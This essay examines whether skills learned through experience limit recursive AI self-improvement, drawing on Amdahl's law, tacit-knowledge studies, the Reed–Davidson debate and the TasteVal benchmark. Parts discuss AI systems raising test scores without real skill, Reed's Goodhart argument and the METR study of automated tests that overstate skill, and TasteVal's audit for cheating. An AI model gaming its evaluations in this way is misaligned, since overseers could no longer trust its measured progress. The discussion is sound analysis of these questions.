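# Whether experience-based research skills limit recursive AI self-improvement

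## AI research as a set of skills, and the self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea is decades old. In 1964, I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion", according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop about automating AI research.

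Most current discussion concerns a narrower version, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements accelerate AI progress while the stock of computing hardware grows little. The research group Epoch AI gives the simplest account of it in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. This version could move fast because it doesn't require building new factories.

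Companies have closed part of the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code its staff added, but that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The company still saw humans as better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. People learn that judgement largely through practice, as they do the skill of keeping a large computing cluster running. How quickly AI systems can learn these skills therefore affects whether the loop closes and how fast it runs if it does.

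### One project from start to finish

Much of a language model's computing time goes to attention, an operation that compares each word of a text with the others. In a modest research project, a researcher might test whether a "sparse" version, which compares each word with only some of the others, would use less computation and perform nearly as well. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers about a task of this kind when he interviewed them about their daily work. Their forecasts are now out of date, but their answers still describe the job well.

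The researcher has to choose the question, such as whether to study sparse attention or one of fifty other ideas. Six of the eight interviewees stressed how much this early planning matters, although it takes little dedicated time. Good work later can't rescue a dull or unimportant topic. Papers help with the choice, but researchers develop a sense of which ideas will work mostly by watching many succeed and fail.

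Researchers then design the experiments, deciding how large a model to test, what to compare it with, and which result would count against the idea. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this is. Senior researchers sometimes hand an idea to a junior colleague to work out in detail, so people can already separate planning an experiment from choosing the question.

Writing the code takes far longer. The researcher builds a simple prototype, then re-engineers it to run efficiently, debugging throughout. One interviewee estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Practice matters here too, but learners can also study the enormous amount of code, bug reports and fixes that programmers have published.

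Running an experiment takes little work when it fits on a few chips, and the interviewees who worked at that scale hardly mentioned it. On a large cluster, it requires specialized skill. Someone has to allocate machines, submit jobs, watch the logs and find faulty network links. One interviewee described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs. Another told Owen that much of the work was dealing with problems in large clusters and would never appear in a typical research paper.

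Suppose the sparse model comes out slightly worse than the original. The idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug, or the training settings that suited the old design may not suit the new one. Owen's interviewees considered interpreting such results among the hardest parts of research to automate, because it requires careful reasoning about a situation nobody has met before. The researcher uses this interpretation to decide whether to drop the idea, repair it or try it on a bigger model. A puzzling result often starts a small project within the larger one, with its own hypothesis and experiments.

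Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the US database that economists use to describe occupations, now divides this work much more finely, into more than sixty tasks. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" alone covers monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware of large clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that these ratings are its staff's own judgement.

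They split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate one part much earlier than another, and they split tasks that need "taste" especially finely because people disagree about those. They also note that a list based on human workflows could be irrelevant if future systems make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

Research taste is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from results. Experimental taste is the part of research taste used to choose and interpret experiments once the problem is fixed. Separating the two lets researchers give people and models the same problem and compare their experimental taste, as researchers have since done with 24 experts. A person may be excellent at testing ideas but poor at coming up with them, and there is no obvious reason this couldn't also be true of a model.

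### What papers leave out

Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not written down and often cannot put into words. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins did the best-known field study of it.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler model before could build another in a few days. A considerable literature soon described the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded did so after visits and telephone calls to a place that already had one, or after a staff member moved between laboratories.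 Even then, the first attempt often failed, and they had to ask again.

Some of the gap was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gives enough to show you have done the thing and "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." The builders themselves also did not know which features mattered. In one case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, a component that people at the time thought insignificant. In another, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked perfectly well.

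So experience showed that one detail mattered and another did not, which the papers had not explained. A researcher moving the sparse-attention idea to a larger model has to know which of several hundred settings matter and which she can leave alone. The published paper may omit this because its authors never found out.

The comparison with lasers is weaker for code, which can be copied exactly, so a team that publishes its code passes on much that a description would lose. Clusters are more like lasers because they are physical equipment with faults of their own. Collins also allowed that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Trial and error can recover what papers omit, but it can take a very long time. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q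 of Sapphire* (2000), Collins described Russian measurements on sapphire that Western scientists had taken twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

### When practice makes judgement reliable

However, experience does not always produce skill. Some professionals practise for decades and gain confidence but little skill. The psychologists Kahneman, who studied the failures of expert intuition, and Klein, who admired it, expected to disagree about this but found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that reliable intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice with good feedback.

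Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found a range of cues, some of which were absent from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme, so tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit. Experienced fire commanders similarly learn to notice when a building is about to collapse. Stock pickers have no comparable cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

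Some parts of AI research meet the conditions better than others. The table roughly sorts the steps of the sparse-attention project by how people learn them and what feedback they get. The waiting times vary greatly with the size of the experiment.

| Step | How people mainly learn it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | By doing, and from mentors | Months or years; few cases per career |
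| Designing experiments | By doing, with help from papers | Hours to days for small experiments |
| Writing and debugging code | From written material and practice | Minutes to days; usually clear |
| Running small jobs | From documentation and practice | Fast and usually clear |
| Running large jobs | By doing, alongside experienced staff | Crashes show at once; subtle faults show late |
| Interpreting results | By doing | Often needs another experiment |
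| Deciding what to do next | By doing | Days for a small step, months for a change of direction |

Debugging comes close to the nurses' situation. Choosing a research direction looks harder to learn from experience, since a researcher sees only a handful of outcomes, and each also depends on code quality, available computing time and what rival groups did meanwhile. Published papers are a skewed substitute because failures seldom reach print. Judgments can also bring about the outcomes that seem to confirm them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A research leader who gives her favourite ideas the best engineers and the most chips could build a similarly misleading record, because those resources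 make the ideas more likely to succeed.

Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which. I expect the same of AI researchers. Their certainty that they have research taste is weak evidence that they do, and the human standard a machine has to reach may be lower for choosing problems than for debugging.

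The same two conditions apply to machines, under other names. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of a person or system carrying out a task, and a model can learn by imitating many of them. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring in which a model practises by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. This practice needs an outcome signal, which is information about whether a choice worked. A model's sample efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to reach a given level of skill. A model with poor sample efficiency can still become expert where it can practise quickly and often, as in debugging. Sample efficiency matters far more where each lesson takes a month on a large cluster. Tom Reed's argument that AI will struggle to learn some research skills starts from the claim that the necessary experience does not yet exist.

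### Why one slow skill matters

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days' worth of the work tenfold but doesn't speed up the other 10 days' worth. The project now takes 9 days plus 10 days, or 19 in total, which is about 5.3 times faster. If AI speeds up the first part a hundredfold, the project is about 9.2 times faster. However fast that part becomes, the other 10 days remain, so the project can never be more than 10 times faster.

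Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work runs *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). The formula also shows where further effort helps most. Once the 90% runs a hundred times faster, doubling its speed again raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to about 9.6, while doubling the speed of the remaining 10% raises it to about 17. Anthropic has already seen a mild case of this, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

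A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, so the loop can be important even if a slow skill limits its speed.

The calculation assumes that tasks cannot replace one another, so every project needs its full 10 days of slow work however fast the other work becomes. In real research, some substitution is possible. Better judgement can halve the number of experiments a project needs, which also saves coding and computing time. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants this, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. A team with weak research taste but very fast engineering might also make up for it by testing ten ideas instead of picking the best one. That uses roughly ten times the computing time if the experiments are the same size, and three of Owen's interviewees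 already thought that a shortage of computing power could hold automation back.

The calculation also assumes that the 90/10 split stays fixed, and experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about this. Toner and colleagues describe one model in which faster progress soon automates the hard tasks too, which raises the limit on the speedup and accelerates progress further. In a second model, those tasks remain hard to automate and Amdahl's law holds. In a third, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and they remain central even while research moves very quickly. Early evidence may not show which model is right, because rapid automation of coding is compatible with all three. The models differ on what happens to the remaining 10%, which depends on how AI systems could gain the experience those tasks require.

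## The argument that the necessary experience does not exist

Many forecasts assume that once AI systems can do AI research, they will soon be able to do nearly everything else. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to earn ever higher scores on its developers' tests without getting much better at the work those tests stand for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

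1. Neither people nor machines become good at most tasks without practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot fill this gap, because even a very efficient learner learns nothing from no data.
4. Simulated practice cannot fill it either, because the AI systems that built the simulation could not tell whether success inside it was real.
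5. Skill in most fields will therefore come only from putting AI to work in those fields and collecting the results.

Reed admits that his claim about what data companies hold is partly a guess.

Reed argues that AI models need to practise, citing how uneven their abilities have been. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week building each environment, which fixes a single failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that if training taught general skill, companies would not need to buy a separate environment for each failure. He accepts that RL may generalise better than this suggests, but by May 2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration.

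### Chess commentary and chess games

Most writing about work is description, commentary or advice. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model trained this way might make convincing remarks about a position without being able to win from it. He sees the same gap in Claude, which writes well about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly.

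AlphaZero, though, learned chess without human games. It mastered the game in about four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. The lack of a record is therefore a serious obstacle only where a learner cannot make and score its own attempts, so Reed's argument depends mostly on the premise about simulation.

He treats coding as an exception because the code in a public repository is the work itself, not a description of it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, coding models would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for it, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. He adds in a footnote that coding is also an exception because an AI company is its own customer for it, so the company sees every day whether its models' code is any good. This second reason applies equally well to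 AI research, which the company also does for itself.

Reed also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that better data explains much of what forecasters credit to better algorithms. Millidge's example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training setup. Millidge calls his view a judgement from experience and proposes testing it directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data to see which change brings the gains. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also gives data a large role but is not sure that it accounts for all of the measured progress. Both writers mainly discuss how much computation a model needs to reach a given ability, rather than how much practice it needs, so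 they support Reed only indirectly.

His evidence that test scores can mislead comes from software. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge fixes to real problems from open-source projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR still found that the automated scores were about 24 percentage points too high.

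METR's study supports the claim that an automated test can overstate skill. It doesn't establish Reed's stronger claim that scores can rise without more code being fit to use, because maintainers' acceptance of AI code rose too, though perhaps more slowly. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model it tested dates from late 2025. The study also suggests a fairly easy remedy, since four reviewers were enough to measure the gap.

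Reed's other reason for doubting simulation, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is more speculative. Data on what customers will buy or voters will support does not exist until they choose, so even a perfect simulator could not contain it. This is a good argument about opening a restaurant, but it is much weaker for a question such as whether sparse attention raises a model's error rate, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

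### From other fields to AI research itself

The essay assumes that AI has already automated AI research and argues that skill at medicine, weapons design or management would not quickly follow. In a July 2026 interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed said that the need for data would also slow the automation of AI research. A person could accept the essay's claim and reject this one, because an automated laboratory might be very good at building its own successor without being able to run a factory. Reed recorded a narration of the essay in August with its argument unchanged, so the interview claim adds to the original rather than replacing it.

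The Transformer article lists research skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments, exercising research taste, coordinating dozens of lines of work, and running clusters "the size of small cities". Much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, he would expect months of recording before training could begin, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the unfamiliar data. Such delays could make the rise of self-improving AI take several years longer. He expects new paradigms, meaning major changes in how models learn or are built, to be especially hard.

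The article gives no calculation to support "several years". TSMC is also a poor test of a software intelligence explosion, which by definition runs mostly on existing chips. The case for delay therefore has to rest on skills used inside the AI company, and Reed's premises about those skills are not equally strong.

The need for practice carries over well, since researchers acquire taste mainly by doing research. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, adds in *My Research Process* that taste from other fields often transfers badly and can bring unhelpful habits. If models are like people in this respect, skill at mathematics or programming won't give them taste in AI research. Nanda's main advice for learning faster is to find a mentor, who can judge a decision long before the project's results show whether it was right. Companies could similarly have experienced staff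 grade a model's proposals, although the model would then also learn the staff's mistakes.

AI companies' own notes and logs contain some of what papers leave out, and the companies can also interview their staff. The relevant data is therefore scarce but not absent, which also weakens the premise about sample efficiency. A learner that becomes a hundred times more efficient would gain nothing if it had no examples, but with a thousand it can learn what once took a hundred thousand.

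The premise about simulation changes most, because a laboratory that trains a small model to test sparse attention is doing AI research rather than simulating it, and can measure the result. Reed argues that AI systems confined to a data centre could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. The systems' own research would give them such a set, though a much narrower one than the whole economy would.

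### Results that teach the wrong lesson

An experiment's result can be correct only at the scale of the experiment. Optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, are one example. AdamW has long been the standard choice, although many papers claim that an alternative trains models 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimizers at four model sizes. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion.

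Some of the larger claims came from weak comparisons. Changing a single AdamW setting in one widely copied training recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many papers had claimed for a new optimizer. Rankings could also flip during a run, so a researcher who stopped early to save money might pick the wrong optimizer. Another team studying the same question at about the same time ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that team used smaller batches of text. A model that practised on thousands of cheap runs could therefore draw the wrong conclusions about optimizers, even with an accurate measurement after every run.

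Small experiments can also make an important idea look modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The researchers estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's leading models. Extending the trend to 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. All the other changes they included account for a combined factor of only about 2.6.

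These totals depend on an extrapolation that Epoch AI puts at about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. A small test would still have picked the transformer as the better design, though it would have badly understated the transformer's value.

The balance between model size and data is a more worrying case, because small tests misled experienced people about it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between a bigger model and more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this rule gave too little to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had measured. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules lead to similar efficiency within the range Kaplan's team tested and diverge beyond it. More experiments in that range might never have exposed the error.

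Researchers can guard against this by testing an idea at several sizes and measuring how the gain changes. But larger tests take longer and cost more, so the most trustworthy results are also the rarest. An AI system that learns from outcomes would get plenty of practice with small tests but very little with large ones, where wrong decisions are most expensive.

An experiment also cannot settle whether its question was worth asking. Researchers can measure how much sparse attention reduces the computation needed to read long documents, but whether the company should have spent months on long documents depends partly on what its customers turn out to need. Reed's point about deployment therefore has some force within AI research after all, because companies learn which abilities to aim for from how their models are used. For recursive self-improvement, one obvious aim is to build models that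 do AI research better. A company can judge progress toward that aim on its own projects, but it has to wait for them to finish.

### Davidson's reply and his concession

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation, responds to the worry about missing experience. When its models are weak at some research task, he writes, an AI company has "unfettered access to the real-world deployment setting", because that setting is its own research. A company designing military drones needs reports from the front, whereas an AI company can watch its model choose experiments badly and work out why. It can then have models think at length to produce better demonstrations, write tests and scoring guides, and build RL environments for the missing skill. Human experts can help with all of this until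 the models overtake them.

Davidson is describing a software intelligence explosion that has already begun. He is much closer to Reed on the earlier stage, in which AI first comes to match people at AI research. He sees abundant data on coding but much less demonstrating good research taste, and he thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise only to a limited degree. If that continues, companies may have to construct data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording researchers' screens. He concludes that data bottlenecks "might significantly delay automating AI R&D", though he has studied this stage less closely than the later ones.

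The concession matters because companies already have the access he describes. Their staff can watch models make poor research decisions today, and this has not yet been enough. During an explosion, companies would have far more AI labour to act on what their staff saw, and it could write tests and build environments very quickly, but it could not make a month-long training run finish in a day.

Davidson told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. They can buy demonstrations and environments, but money is less useful when the missing information is the outcome of a long experiment, unless the company can run many such experiments at once.

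Davidson also denies that AI must master every research skill before progress speeds up. In his account, the explosion starts when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much progress as its human researchers would alone, without recent AI tools. According to a footnote in Forethought's version of the essay, people would in practice still do the work for which little data exists at that point. If AI systems had to do that work without people, they would get by through constant testing and very long deliberation, which Davidson calls "a major drag" but not a fatal one. By Amdahl's law, any tasks left to people would limit the speed of the whole process unless the AI systems found ways to need less of that work.

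Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion itself take more than twice as long, even allowing for the need to master techniques that no human has written about. He and Reed therefore agree that some research skills will be hard to teach, and disagree mainly about how long that will delay progress.

### What it would take to choose better experiments

A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter suggests that the difficulty could last well into Davidson's explosion. The commenter thinks there is a good chance that accelerating progress without more computing power is difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Research keeps moving into new areas, so researchers must keep developing research taste in them, and a slow learner would fall behind.

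*You Can't Skip Exploration*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that to choose better experiments than it does now, an AI system needs at least one of three things: more observations, faster learning from each observation, or longer deliberation to make up for weak research taste.

Copies of a model can share what they observe, so together they could gather more research experience than any person does in a lifetime. But the stock of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion, so running more experiments means running smaller ones, unless an experiment of the same size comes to need less compute. The optimizer results show how smaller experiments can mislead a researcher.

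AI starts furthest behind in learning speed. Davidson estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. Models learn far more efficiently from material given to them during a task, though less flexibly than people and over shorter periods. They also start with some relevant knowledge. The forum essay points out that AI could already discuss experimental design sensibly in 2025, though sometimes at a basic level, using hints of taste in its training data.

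Deliberation is the easiest of the three to increase, since a fast model can compare hundreds of designs before it runs one. But it must rely on its existing sense of what makes a good experiment. If that includes a mistaken assumption that gains on small models carry over to large ones, more deliberation may only reinforce the mistake. Reasoning could also cast doubt on the assumption, but the model would still need a larger experiment to test it.

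Taste also goes out of date as a field advances, and according to the essay this can happen very quickly in AI. As a rough calculation, suppose a laboratory's experiments add *g* units of taste each month, while a fraction *d* of its existing taste becomes obsolete. Its stock of taste settles at *g*/*d*. If automation makes the field move ten times faster and also yields ten times as many informative results, both *g* and *d* rise tenfold and the stock stays the same. If the available chips allow only three times as many informative results, the stock falls to 30% of its former level. To prevent that, the AI systems would have to learn about 3.3 times as much from each result.

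## Designing experiments: models against 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems can choose good experiments by giving 20 models and 24 human experts the same problem and the same chip, then comparing how far they got. Earlier tests had mostly mixed research judgement with programming skill, or had asked models to rank papers whose results were already known. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, wanted to separate judgement from programming and score it by the results of running the experiments.

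### How a run works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which are unpublished so that no model can train on them. The instructions for a ninth task, left out of the test, are public. The person or model attempting it gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts clean text, averaged equally across the nine languages.

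The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. If every language gets an equal share, about 55 million tokens, the model will train on the entire Zulu collection between four and five times, including its spam and cookie notices. Filtering those out leaves less Zulu to repeat. It isn't obvious how many repetitions still help or whether the best pages should come last, and testing each guess takes computing time.

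The person or model being tested plays the Researcher, who describes an experiment in words and later interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without offering conclusions. It isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back rather than filling the gap. Other models check the messages in both directions to keep the Researcher from dictating code and the Coder from giving research advice.

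Each run has 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Only time when the chip is busy counts, so thinking and reading don't use up any of the 40 hours, but the whole run must take under 120 hours. The Researcher sees how each attempt scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden second set, which guards against tuning an answer to quirks of the first.

The experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject before they started. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. This is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt, particularly because a model's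 result is its average over six runs per task, not its best run. But the standard is only the best of about three people working alone, without the AI help that many researchers now have.

### Measuring taste in computing time

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score, and a model passes that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed about 7% of its 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match its final score.

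Because each run does one experiment at a time, a 2x multiplier means finishing in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean a company could get the same research from half as many chips. Extra chips allow more experiments at once, while extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before designing the next experiment.

If every model were compared directly with the experts, all those that finished below the experts' first attempt would get the same multiplier, and those that beat the experts would get no credit for the size of their lead. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of about its own age (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. This means the multipliers for the newest models are based partly on a comparison with Opus 5.0. The conversion adds uncertainty, but measuring every model directly against the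 experts made little difference to the recent trend.

The table gives the results for some of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak answer gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
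| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempt per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are just eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed either result. An AI auditor looked for cheating, and people checked whatever it flagged. They found none in the final submissions of the leading models.

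The models were also far cheaper. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, whose salary made up most of the cost. A company could spend the difference on more runs or more thinking by the model, so the model's lead might be considerably larger at equal cost.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder does not seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when the work was divided, a difference well within the margin of error. When working alone, it trained about three times as many models but scored its work about half as often.

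### Why efficiency rose faster than final scores

From 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), so by this measure experimental taste began improving much faster about a year ago. Final scores, the other measure of taste, show no clear change of pace and have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) across the whole period.

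The likely explanation is that progress slows during a run, so small gains near the expert's best score save a lot of computing time. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.7 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.7 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A later model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert's 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles each time, even though the second improvement in score is half the size of the first.

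Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold while the final score roughly tripled. The multiplier rose about eightfold more between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, but the final score rose only about 60%. Steady improvement in final scores could therefore make the multiplier accelerate without any sudden change in how fast models were getting better at research.

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's checks fits this account. When they cut the runs short, while scores were presumably still climbing steeply, the multiplier's recent doubling time got longer and the final score's got shorter, which brought the two trends closer together. But the final scores are noisy enough to hide some real acceleration. A statistical test for a break in their trend found one at the same date, December 2025, though the evidence was weak.

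The faster trend still matters, because a model that reaches the same result in half the computing time makes each chip more productive. Forecasters treat experimental taste this way, as a multiplier on computing power. But doubling efficiency every three months does not make results twice as good. On these tasks, a model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts finished only about 14% ahead of them.

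The 3.0-month figure is also based on less than a year of releases. The estimate stayed near three months without the two newest models and under other changes to the method. The date of the break is less certain. It fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in about half of the resampled datasets, and usually on a nearby release in the others.

### What the experts still did better

Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. If those scores typically vary by 0.02, an apparent gain of 0.01 from a new idea may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any gain smaller than that if they had seen it only once. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

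Fable 5.1 tended to pack several training runs into a single experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, roughly twice as many as the best models, and cancelled more of them partway through. Fable 5.1 rarely dropped an idea mid-experiment unless something had broken.

These habits are well known and covered in textbooks, so it is a little odd that the models had not picked them up. Part of the reason may be that the tasks deliberately have little noise in their scoring, which makes skipping repeats less risky. The same carelessness would do more harm on a problem where a lucky result could send a team in the wrong direction for a month.

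Newer models make better use of a long run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved on their best answer after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models often settled on their first workable approach and spent the rest of the time adjusting its settings.

More deliberation may also help. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and search the literature more widely. It became about 1.38 times as efficient, a gain worth about six weeks of progress between models, but it cost 53% more. The interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough that there may have been no gain. The forum essay on exploration suggested that very long deliberation might make up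 for weak taste, and this result mildly supports that.

### Recombining known methods

To find out how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web search label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A submission counted as "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published components in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one component, and "invented" if it contained a component that was not in the literature.

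None of the 540 counted as invented. The labelling model also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including ideas that had failed. More efficient runs did tend to go beyond tuning, and most runs that achieved at least half the experts' efficiency produced composed submissions.

None of the experts' submissions counted as invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The experts were presumably capable of inventing a method but did not do so with one chip and 40 hours, perhaps because recombining known methods was a safer use of the time. The result is therefore little evidence of whether models could invent something when a problem requires it. The models overtook the experts at research that did not require invention, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

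### Working without a scoring rule

Researchers at AI companies seldom have a score that measures exactly how well they are doing. If they want a model to give better advice, for instance, they first have to decide how to recognize better advice, and their measure may be a poor one.

Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks to see how much this matters. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and saw no scores while working. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by about 60%, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring rule, and no one knows how much worse they would have done without it, so these figures probably make the models look worse against people than they are.

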